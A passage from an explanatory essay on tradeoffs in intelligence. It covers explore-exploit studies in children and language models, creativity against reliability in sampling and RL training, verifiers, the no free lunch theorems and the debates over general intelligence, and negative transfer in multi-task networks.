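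They were not quite on the frontier, though, because they valued information somewhat more than an ideal player would and made some choices at random, which an ideal player would not do. Still, randomness may be a sensible shortcut. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that finding the best choice is computationally intractable in most problems of this kind, but well-tuned random exploration can do nearly as well.

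Children seem to balance exploring and exploiting differently from adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) describes an experiment in which 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults decided which of 16 blocks to put on a machine. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and three of these four types were "zaffs". Each zaff put on the machine earned a child one sticker, or an adult one star worth two cents, and each non-zaff lost them two stickers or stars. A player who put a block aside gained and lost nothing, but didn't find out whether it was a zaff. Someone who lost two stars on a white striped block might therefore conclude that all white blocks were bad, avoid them from then on and never discover the mistake.

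Adults fell into the trap more often. The odds of identifying the correct rule were about ten times as high for four- and five-year-olds as for adults, and about three times as high for six- and seven-year-olds. But the youngest group finished with 8.75 stickers on average, compared with 10.53 for the older children and 11.16 for adults. Only the youngest group's shortfall was statistically significant. Children and adults made similar guesses about which blocks were zaffs, but when they expected a block to be bad, the youngest children still tried it about 76% of the time and adults about 6%.

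The comparison is imperfect because the adults took part online, while the children played in person and could see the blocks they had already tried, sorted as a memory aid. But people of any age who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the rule, and age made no detectable difference once Liquin and Gopnik controlled for the number of blocks tried. In a further study, children who saw the evidence that adults typically collect learned like adults, and vice versa.

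Neither group was on the frontier in this game. Since the machine responded consistently, a player could try each of the four types once, lose two stickers on the single bad one, and then accept every zaff. They would then know the whole rule and finish with 14 stickers, more than the average for any group. So the results show that children and adults have different habits, but not that anyone had to give up this many stickers to learn the rule.

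*Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a second experiment that found a similar pattern. Visitors to a Berlin museum had 25 clicks to find rewards hidden under tiles. Children tried a larger number of different tiles, while adults searched near the rewards they had already found and scored higher.

Gopnik's *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* offers an evolutionary explanation, in which humans explore when young and exploit what they have learned as adults. Young rats similarly approach a cue that leads to a shock rather than an uninformative one, especially when their mother is present, while adult rats do the opposite. On this account, an individual occupies two points on the frontier at different ages, and parents bear much of the burden of the exploratory stage.

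### How language models explore

Early language models explored badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave three models, the best of them GPT-4, a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 almost never pressed the best button after the opening rounds in more than 60% of runs. In some other set-ups it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally. The only set-up that worked used a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, listed each button's average reward so far and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

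Some of this still holds. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) gave language-model agents 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two other agents. Over 30 runs, they typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB usually found the better partner. A model that can run code could use UCB on a problem this simple, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that summarizing past results becomes much harder in complicated settings.

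*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the weakness by separating gathering evidence from using it. In its game, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then had to identify the one that differed. People succeeded in about 61% of games, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini, while a perfect player would have succeeded in 67.8%.

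Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Longer reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut those from poor button choices by only 3.0. Pressing a button in this game neither gained nor lost the player anything, so the models could have explored better without giving up any reward. Their poor exploration is therefore a flaw in the models, not evidence of a tradeoff.

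*Look Before You Leap* (2026) supports this reading. Its agents had up to 100 steps to explore an unfamiliar environment without a task, and still explored poorly. Poor initial exploration could even lower their success on later tasks. Prior knowledge also affects exploration, as *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that the meanings of the options' names bias how models explore. Favouring the option that sounds best helps when its name is apt but hurts when it is misleading, which is the same tradeoff Lattimore describes. Training may make exploration worse if it makes a model's output less varied, since the model then has fewer options to compare.

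### What more resources change

Extra computing power helps most if it lets a mind learn about options without choosing them. Lattimore compares the bandit problem with one in which the learner sees, after every round, the reward each option would have given. In the second problem, a learner can keep its regret constant on one favoured option while losing very little on the others. An accurate simulation would have the same effect, because the learner could try options in it by using computation instead of giving up reward, but somebody would still have to collect the data to build it.

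Prior knowledge helps in a similar way. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) showed that a player who knows the best option's average and the size of the gap, Δ, but not which option is best, can keep regret below Δ + 16/Δ however long the game lasts. With a gap of 0.2, the limit is about 80. The player must still lose at least 1/Δ, or 5 points, because the only way to identify the best option is to try the options.

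A machine can also run many copies of itself. If a hundred copies each play 1,000 rounds of the two-option game, share their results, and start by trying both options five times, they have 500 trials of each option after ten rounds. Their combined regret is then about 115 points, or just over one point per copy, while a single player loses 33. People also share discoveries, but more slowly and in less detail.

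Copies and long games help much less if the world keeps changing. Suppose the better option is picked again at random after every 1,000 rounds, and the player knows when this happens. For a lone player, 100,000 rounds then amount to a hundred separate short games, and total regret is about 3,260 instead of 115. The loss per round stays at 0.033 however long the player plays. A player who isn't told about the changes has to keep checking the option that looks worse, and loses more.

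Irreversible choices are harder still. If one of two unmarked switches permanently shuts down a power station, a player who must press one with no other evidence has a 50% chance of being wrong, however intelligent it is. Making a million copies of the player doesn't help if they all depend on the same station, because the first wrong press shuts it down for all of them. A more capable player might work out from the wiring which switch is safe, but only if it can inspect the wiring before choosing.

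## Creativity against reliability

Creative work, like exploring, often fails, because most unusual ideas are bad. A mind that considers many unusual ideas may find good ones that a cautious mind misses, but it will also make more mistakes. If nothing can prevent those extra mistakes, no mind can be both the most inventive and the most dependable.

### Loose filters in people

Latent inhibition is the tendency to ignore things that have proved irrelevant before. It saves effort, but it can also make people miss a detail that has become useful. *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences* reports that in a 2003 study of Harvard undergraduates by Carson and colleagues, the most eminent creative achievers were seven times more likely to have reduced latent inhibition. Reduced latent inhibition also occurs in acute schizophrenia, so it can be dangerous.

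Later evidence is mixed. *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* describes a batting game in which some participants had already seen a cue when it meant nothing. Those who later made the best use of the cue were also better at thinking of new uses for everyday objects. But *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?* found that more creative people had stronger cognitive inhibition, not weaker. The two studies measured inhibition differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

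Brain stimulation offers a more direct test because it changes one person's brain instead of comparing different people. Evangelia Chrysikou and colleagues argued in 2013 that weaker control by the prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people stay on task, makes it easier to generate ideas. The reasoning, according to *Using Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation to Enhance Creative Cognition*, is that a less inhibited mind considers information it would otherwise reject too early. *Improvement in creativity after transcranial random noise stimulation* reports that people came up with more uncommon uses for objects when Chrysikou's team used a weak electric current to make the prefrontal cortex less excitable.

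It is less clear how far such effects can be trusted. In *Augmenting ideational fluency in a creativity task*, Chrysikou, Morrow and colleagues (2021) warn that the effects vary considerably in robustness between laboratories, and that studies have linked new ideas to both increases and decreases in prefrontal activity. To address the problem, they tried twelve electrode arrangements on 246 people.

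Creative people do slightly better than others on intelligence tests, although we might expect them to do badly if loose filtering makes people both more inventive and less careful. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people. It found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and real creative achievements, with a stronger link in the sciences than in the arts.

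A positive correlation between people can coexist with a conflict inside each of them. Suppose everyone has some capacity R to divide between inventiveness x and reliability y, so that x = R/2 + t and y = R/2 − t. Here t is how loosely a person filters ideas, and raising it by one point adds a point to x and takes a point from y. If R and t vary independently across people, then:

correlation of x and y = (Var(R)/4 − Var(t)) / (Var(R)/4 + Var(t))

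Everyone in this model faces a strict tradeoff, yet the correlation is 0.25 if Var(R)/4 is five thirds of Var(t). This is because people with more capacity do better at both, and differences in capacity outweigh differences in how people divide it. A correlation of 0.25 could also arise without any tradeoff, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether there is one. An intelligence test also measures reliability only indirectly.

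Carson's own theory resembles this model. As *The Manic Idea Creator?* summarizes it, loose filtering gives people access to unusual thoughts, and high intelligence and good working memory help them make good use of those thoughts. People with low intelligence and poor working memory are more likely to be overwhelmed. A person with enough capacity can also generate ideas freely first and then select among them strictly.

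### Temperature and originality

Language models have an explicit setting for how freely they generate. A model gives every possible next token a score z and then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(z/T). The number T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the model stick to its favorite tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. For three tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the effect is:

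| Temperature | Likeliest token | Second token | Third token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models complete stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that appeared nowhere in a model's training data, and quality by scores from another model, GPT-4o. As they raised the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2, originality rose and quality fell. A moderate increase improved the balance between the two, but beyond some point quality fell faster than originality rose. Asking for novelty in the prompt also tended to raise originality and lower quality somewhat.

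Larger models mostly did better. On the household problems, quality rose from 0.28 for the one-billion-parameter OLMo to 0.46 for the seven-billion-parameter one, while originality (for five-word sequences) barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. On poetry, originality rose instead, with almost no loss of quality. Further training to follow instructions moved the frontier between quality and originality more, raising the seven-billion model's poetry from 0.39 to 0.62 in quality and from 0.41 to 0.71 in originality. There were exceptions. In another family, Pythia, a larger model wrote worse story endings than a smaller one.

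Human answers to the household problems scored 0.91 for quality and 0.60 for originality, while the best of these small models scored 0.62 and 0.56. The models therefore had room to improve on both measures at once. However, counting unseen word sequences is a crude measure of originality, because nonsense scores higher than a new idea expressed in familiar words.

### Breadth and made-up facts

Computer scientists have also proved theorems relating the breadth of a model's output to its errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. If the training data omits such a fact, the model has no rule for working it out. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, which they define as models whose statements generated with a given probability make up, on average, that share of real text.

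Suppose 20% of real statements about lunches are facts the model never saw in training. To be calibrated, it must give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The share of training facts that appear exactly once provides a good estimate of the unseen share, which leads to a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

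hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and 20% of facts seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must make things up at least 19.3% of the time when it writes about lunches. The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one such fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the result guarantees hallucination only if the unseen share is larger than the error terms.

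Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination isn't inevitable. A model can avoid it by giving up calibration and declining to state facts it never saw, and they note that developers' later training reduces hallucination but makes models somewhat less calibrated. Their theorem also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the data. The conflict is therefore between telling the truth and imitating the full range of human text, and someone who wants correct answers doesn't need that imitation. More data may not remove the conflict, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the data grows.

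Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a different conflict, between consistency and breadth. A model sees examples of valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. It is consistent if the probability that it can produce an invalid string falls to zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen. Covering only part of the language is called "mode collapse".

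Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers above some unknown lower limit. After seeing many examples, the lowest of which is −40, a model can safely produce any larger number. If it goes below −40, it may produce invalid strings, but if it doesn't, it may miss infinitely many valid ones. More examples don't remove the uncertainty, because every finite set has a lowest number, and no rule for when to go lower works in all cases.

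By the general theorem, a model can't have both consistency and breadth if no algorithm could learn to identify the languages in the collection of possible languages from valid examples alone. Most interesting collections meet this condition. The theorem covers every model that writes one token at a time, however long it computes before each token, so extra computing power doesn't help. But if the model also sees examples marked as invalid, it can achieve both for any countable list of candidate languages. In the example, one invalid number would show that there is a lower limit.

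The theorem also depends on a very demanding definition of breadth. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg (2026) recalls an earlier proof that a model can always avoid invalid strings in the long run and still cover half of the language, if coverage is measured by average density. A writer who never made a mistake and could produce half of all good sentences would seem creative enough, although the missing half might contain the most interesting ones.

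### One try or many

Researchers measure a related conflict with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose model A solves half of the problems with a probability of 0.5 per attempt and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem with a probability of 0.1:

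| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 41% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |

A is more reliable and B can solve a wider range of problems, so neither is better in both respects. But a model that solved every problem with a probability of 0.5 would beat both at any number of attempts. On a single problem, raising the model's chance of success per attempt also raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for every k. Training can lower pass@k across a set of problems only if it lowers the model's chance of solving some of them.

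In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a common training method made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. In this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before training than after. In a separate experiment, training raised the success rate on one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

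Training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions that the originals could already find. Raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's did not close the gap, so the training had changed more than the amount of randomness. Teaching a model with worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of solutions it could find.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that original models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as correct only if another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this standard, the trained model they tested beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This is a fair criticism of tests with short numerical answers, but it can't be the whole explanation,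 because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where guesses rarely pass all the test cases. They also read the original model's successful attempts at the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 questions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't increase the number of problems it can solve. Yet most training goes to such problems and makes the model's answers more uniform. In their experiment, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only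 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed on all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

In other experiments, both measures improved. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, report that training on mathematics raised a model's success on a planning task from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. More often, they saw the first figure rise and the second fall. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters. Its success rate with 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate with one attempt kept rising. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256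 from adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of a model's range. The loss of range is therefore common, but it results from particular training methods, and a model can become more reliable without it.

A similar dispute concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, followed eleven models through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy R rose as their entropy H fell, along a curve of the form:

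R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b differ from case to case. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. If the curve always held, a model would lose variety as it gained accuracy until it had no entropy left, and its accuracy could never exceed b − a.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by adjusting the training to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, and ended higher than in ordinary training. Cui and colleagues' remedy also slows the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running the method, reports average gains over standard training of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The curve therefore describes training in which developers do not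 intervene to maintain entropy.

Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of how varied a model's ideas are, since a model can word one idea in many ways. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes a case where a model's strategies become less varied while its token entropy rises.

### Generate widely, then check

Although Model B has only a 10% success rate, it becomes more useful than A when paired with a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. It can make twenty attempts at each problem, discard the failures, deliver correct answers to 88% of the problems and report that it found no answer to the rest. The system then appears both inventive and reliable to anyone who sees only the final output, though it requires more computation.

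Mathematics suits this arrangement especially well. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that on October 18, 2026, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day the proof was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Failed ideas that come before a proof like this don't make it less certain. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but this is much easier than finding the proof.

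Without a verifier, extra attempts help much less. B could give its most common answer, but if it makes one particular mistake 15% of the time, that mistake will usually be the most common answer, and more attempts make this more likely. An unreliable verifier also helps less when good ideas are rare, so a mind whose good ideas are rarer needs better judgment. If a verifier accepts every good idea and 5% of bad ones, 69% of the accepted ideas will be good when one idea in ten is good, but only 2% will be when one in a thousand is. For 95% of the accepted ideas to be good in the second case, the verifier could accept no more than about one bad idea in 19,000.

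Many creative tasks have no exact verifier. In Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's quality scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.53 to 0.62, too weakly to pick out one excellent story among thousands. The lack of a verifier also affects training. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, and proposes learning from demonstrations instead. More intelligent minds may also be better judges, so the conflict between creativity and reliability could weaken as both generation and judgment improve.

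In other fields a good verifier exists but is slow or expensive. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes years and needs patients, so a mind with a thousand ideas for drugs can test only a few. Which kind of mind is better depends on how many ideas can be tested. With five trials for each disease, model A would find cures for 48% of diseases and model B for 41%, but with twenty trials B would be far ahead.

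## No free lunch theorems and the dispute over general minds

The problem determines whether a cautious mind or an inventive one finds more cures. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a much broader result of this kind, that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Hoel named his principle after these theorems, and other writers have used them to argue that no mind can be general.

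### Why every method ties

In Wolpert and Macready's setting, a problem assigns a value to each of a finite number of options. A search method checks one option at a time, without repeats, and uses the values found so far to choose the next. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods are equally likely to find any given sequence of values. So someone looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better by climbing than by walking downhill or picking places at random, on average over all possible landscapes.

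An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible problems, from 000 to 111. Whichever box a searcher opens first holds a prize in four of the eight. If it is empty, four problems remain, and whichever box the searcher opens next holds a prize in two of them. Every searcher therefore finds a prize within two boxes in six of the eight problems.

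The counterpart for learning, which Wolpert published in 1996, concerns the prediction of labels the learner hasn't seen. Let three points each have a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. If the first two are 0 and 1, the full sequence must be 010 or 011, and any guess is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same goes for the other three pairs the learner could have seen, so every rule is right in exactly four of the eight cases:

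| Labels | Repeat the last label | Reverse the last label | Always guess 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | right | wrong | right |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | wrong | right | right |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong | right |
| 101 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 110 | wrong | right | right |
| 111 | right | wrong | wrong |

The result is the same with more points. If a learner has seen ten of 20 labels, there are 1,024 ways to fill in the other ten, and any learner gets five of the ten right on average across all those ways.

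The no free lunch theorems depend on the assumption that every possible problem counts equally. Under that assumption, nothing a learner has seen is evidence about what it hasn't seen. Even after a coin has landed heads a thousand times, the sequence that continues with heads and the one that continues with tails have the same weight, so the learner should still expect tails half the time.

### Worlds with patterns

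If each label instead matches the one before it 90% of the time, the sequences 000 and 111 each have a probability of 40.5%, while 010 and 101 each have a probability of only 0.5%. A learner who repeats the last label is right 90% of the time, and one who reverses it is right 10% of the time. Reversing is still the better rule on four of the eight sequences, but those four rarely occur.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. The set has to be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. If each digit stands for a box, with 1 for a prize and 0 for no prize, the set 001, 010 and 100 is closed, so every box is an equally good place to start.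 In the set 000, 001, 011 and 111, which is not closed, the third box holds a prize in three of the four problems and the first box in only one, so a searcher who knows the set should start with the third. Closed sets are rare, making up 15 of the 255 possible sets with three boxes and 2,047 of about 10^308 with ten.

Real problems do have patterns, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure them with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A short program can produce a million zeros, but a random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. At most one string in 524,288 of any given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. So if all problems count equally, problems with nothing to learn make up almost all of the total. But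 when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real image and table datasets, they saved far more space on most of them than random labels would allow.

For general minds, it matters more whether different fields share their patterns, since a separate kind of pattern in every field would still require a specialist in each. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each feature, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. The team attributes this to a bias toward simple solutions, which they also found in language models, even before any training. In another experiment, they combined a small network suited to small datasets with a large one suited to big datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one.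 The combination did well on both, but it required training two networks.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the theorems never recommended treating all problems as equally likely, and that the existence of patterns doesn't by itself justify any method. If labels usually alternated, the learner who reverses the last label would instead be right 90% of the time. We could watch a longer sequence to find out which kind of world we are in, but only if we assume that the pattern will continue. A preference for simple explanations is also an assumption, and it works only in some worlds.

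In Wolpert's best example, two scientists choose between the same set of methods. One adopts whichever method has best predicted data held back for testing, and the other adopts whichever has predicted them worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify learning from experience by mathematics alone, and a version of it goes back to the philosopher David Hume. But it is no worse for a superintelligence than for a person or a mouse. Anyone who argues against superhuman minds by weighting all problems equally must also accept that choosing the method that has predicted data best is no better than choosing the one that has predicted them worst.

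### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the cost of generality

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the theorem to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. He reasoned that general intelligence does not exist because no method beats chance across all problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed that anyone drew conclusions about AI from what he considered a trivial fact about random problems.

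Chollet had a better argument from biology. He wrote that human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and a head that moves. If minds need such expectations to learn, improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings may achieve little.

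In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that every mind needs some assumptions but argued that broad ones can cost very little. One of his examples is a coin that may be biased. A specialist always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no particular bias in mind and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). The table shows the average probability that each gives to the side that actually comes up. (The average is a geometric mean, which punishes confident mistakes.)

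| Heads in 1,000 flips | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 730 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 500 | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| 70 | 28.9% | 77.3% |

The specialist does 0.2 percentage points better on its own coin and much worse on the others. But Laplace's rule cannot detect that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which a person would notice. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an idealized method that considers every pattern a computer could generate and favors those with shorter programs. He concludes that in a world like ours, minds can be roughly ordered from narrower to broader, and that the broader ones need not do much worse on random data.

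The coin example measures only the predictive accuracy a broad mind loses while it learns. It leaves out computation. Laplace's rule needs very little, but Solomonoff induction needs an unlimited amount, so breadth could still be a disadvantage for a mind with finite computing power.

Yudkowsky considered the question about the octopus body open but not very relevant. People at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, just as they learn to fly planes. They can also walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the regularities they rely on hold there too. He then asked why Chollet's argument didn't also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet had partly answered this in his essay, where he wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape" and that our abilities come mostly from civilization. But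 an AI could learn from human civilization too, for instance by reading the internet, so this doesn't show that humans are near a limit.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

The argument resumed in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only think of themselves as general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk took Hassabis's side.

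Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis made a weaker claim, that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, so such a mind could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

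Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, responded in February 2026 that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They wrote that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argued that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

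The arithmetic supports them. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts covers about 10^18 cases, so a mind with 10^15 bits of memory couldn't store most such rules. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, and counting each one as a blind spot weights all problems equally again. Chess and echolocation are more persuasive examples because both have plenty of structure and humans are still bad at them.

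Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A very simple computer can run any program if it has unlimited time and memory, so being a Turing machine does not distinguish a great mind from a feeble one. (Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, still don't meet the standard because they can take in only a finite amount of text at once.) Minds differ instead in how much they can learn with the resources they have, and Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure intelligence in much this way, by how fast a system acquires new skills.

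Their best argument for specialization also rests on limited resources. Planning in an arbitrary environment can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, while a specialist can ignore most situations and exploit the structure of the rest. Training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them, which researchers call negative transfer. DeepMind's AlphaFold made large gains in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that one task. This is good evidence that a specialist tends to outperform a generalist with the same resources, but a machine may have far more resources than a human brain.

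### Being the best and being better than humans

Much of this dispute, like Kelly and Hoel's argument, rests on confusing being the best at everything with being far better than humans at everything humans care about. The theorems do support the claim that no mind is best at everything. In one version that Goldblum and colleagues describe, every learner has some task on which it is likely to do badly while another learner does perfectly.

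The no free lunch theorems don't support the claim that machines can't far exceed humans. Suppose people care about one in a million of all possible problems, and a machine gets 40 percentage points more of those right than people do. For the overall averages to match, the machine has to do worse than people on the remaining problems by an average of only 0.00004 percentage points. Almost all of those problems have no pattern, so nobody would notice the loss. The theorems don't guarantee that anyone can build such a machine, but they don't rule it out.

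Goldfeder and colleagues do not deny that machines could surpass humans this broadly. They propose that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They expect it to need a variety of specialized parts, and it might not excel at every task at once. Still, their proposal is much closer to Hassabis's view than to Kelly's prediction that no single entity will outperform us at everything we do.

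A different kind of limit could still support Kelly and Hoel's view. The online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no free lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, because we only need minds that perform well in almost all environments. But it says that generalizing might be very hard for some deeper reason. If so, the difficulty should appear when a single system has to learn many of the tasks people care about.

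## Training one network on many tasks

A neural network stores what it learns in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's errors. If the network learns several tasks, most of its parameters serve all of them, and the best values for one task may be poor for another. Learning one task can then make the network worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a reason for AI to specialize. Whether negative transfer supports Kelly and Hoel, and how strongly, depends on its cause. The main cause is easiest to see in a network with a single parameter.

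### Two tasks and one parameter

Let w be the parameter, and let the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, be (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. The loss on task A is lowest when w is 1, and the loss on task B is lowest when w is −1. If both tasks count equally, the best shared value is 0, which leaves a loss of 1 on each. Giving task A 90% of the weight moves the best value to 0.8 and changes the losses to 0.04 and 3.24. Anywhere between −1 and 1, lowering one loss raises the other.

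Training lowers the loss by moving against its gradient, which for a single parameter is the slope. At w = 3 the gradients are 4 for task A and 8 for task B, so a smaller w would help both. At w = 0 they are −2 and 2, which cancel, so training on both tasks together stops there.

Suppose the network has a second parameter, v, and uses w + v on task A and w − v on task B. Both losses are then 0 when w is 0 and v is 1. The tradeoff existed only because the network lacked capacity, though the network now has to identify which task it has been given. If training starts with both parameters at 0, the two tasks' gradients still have opposite signs for w, but they have the same sign for v. The full gradients are at right angles, so a very small step that helps one task leaves the other's loss almost unchanged.

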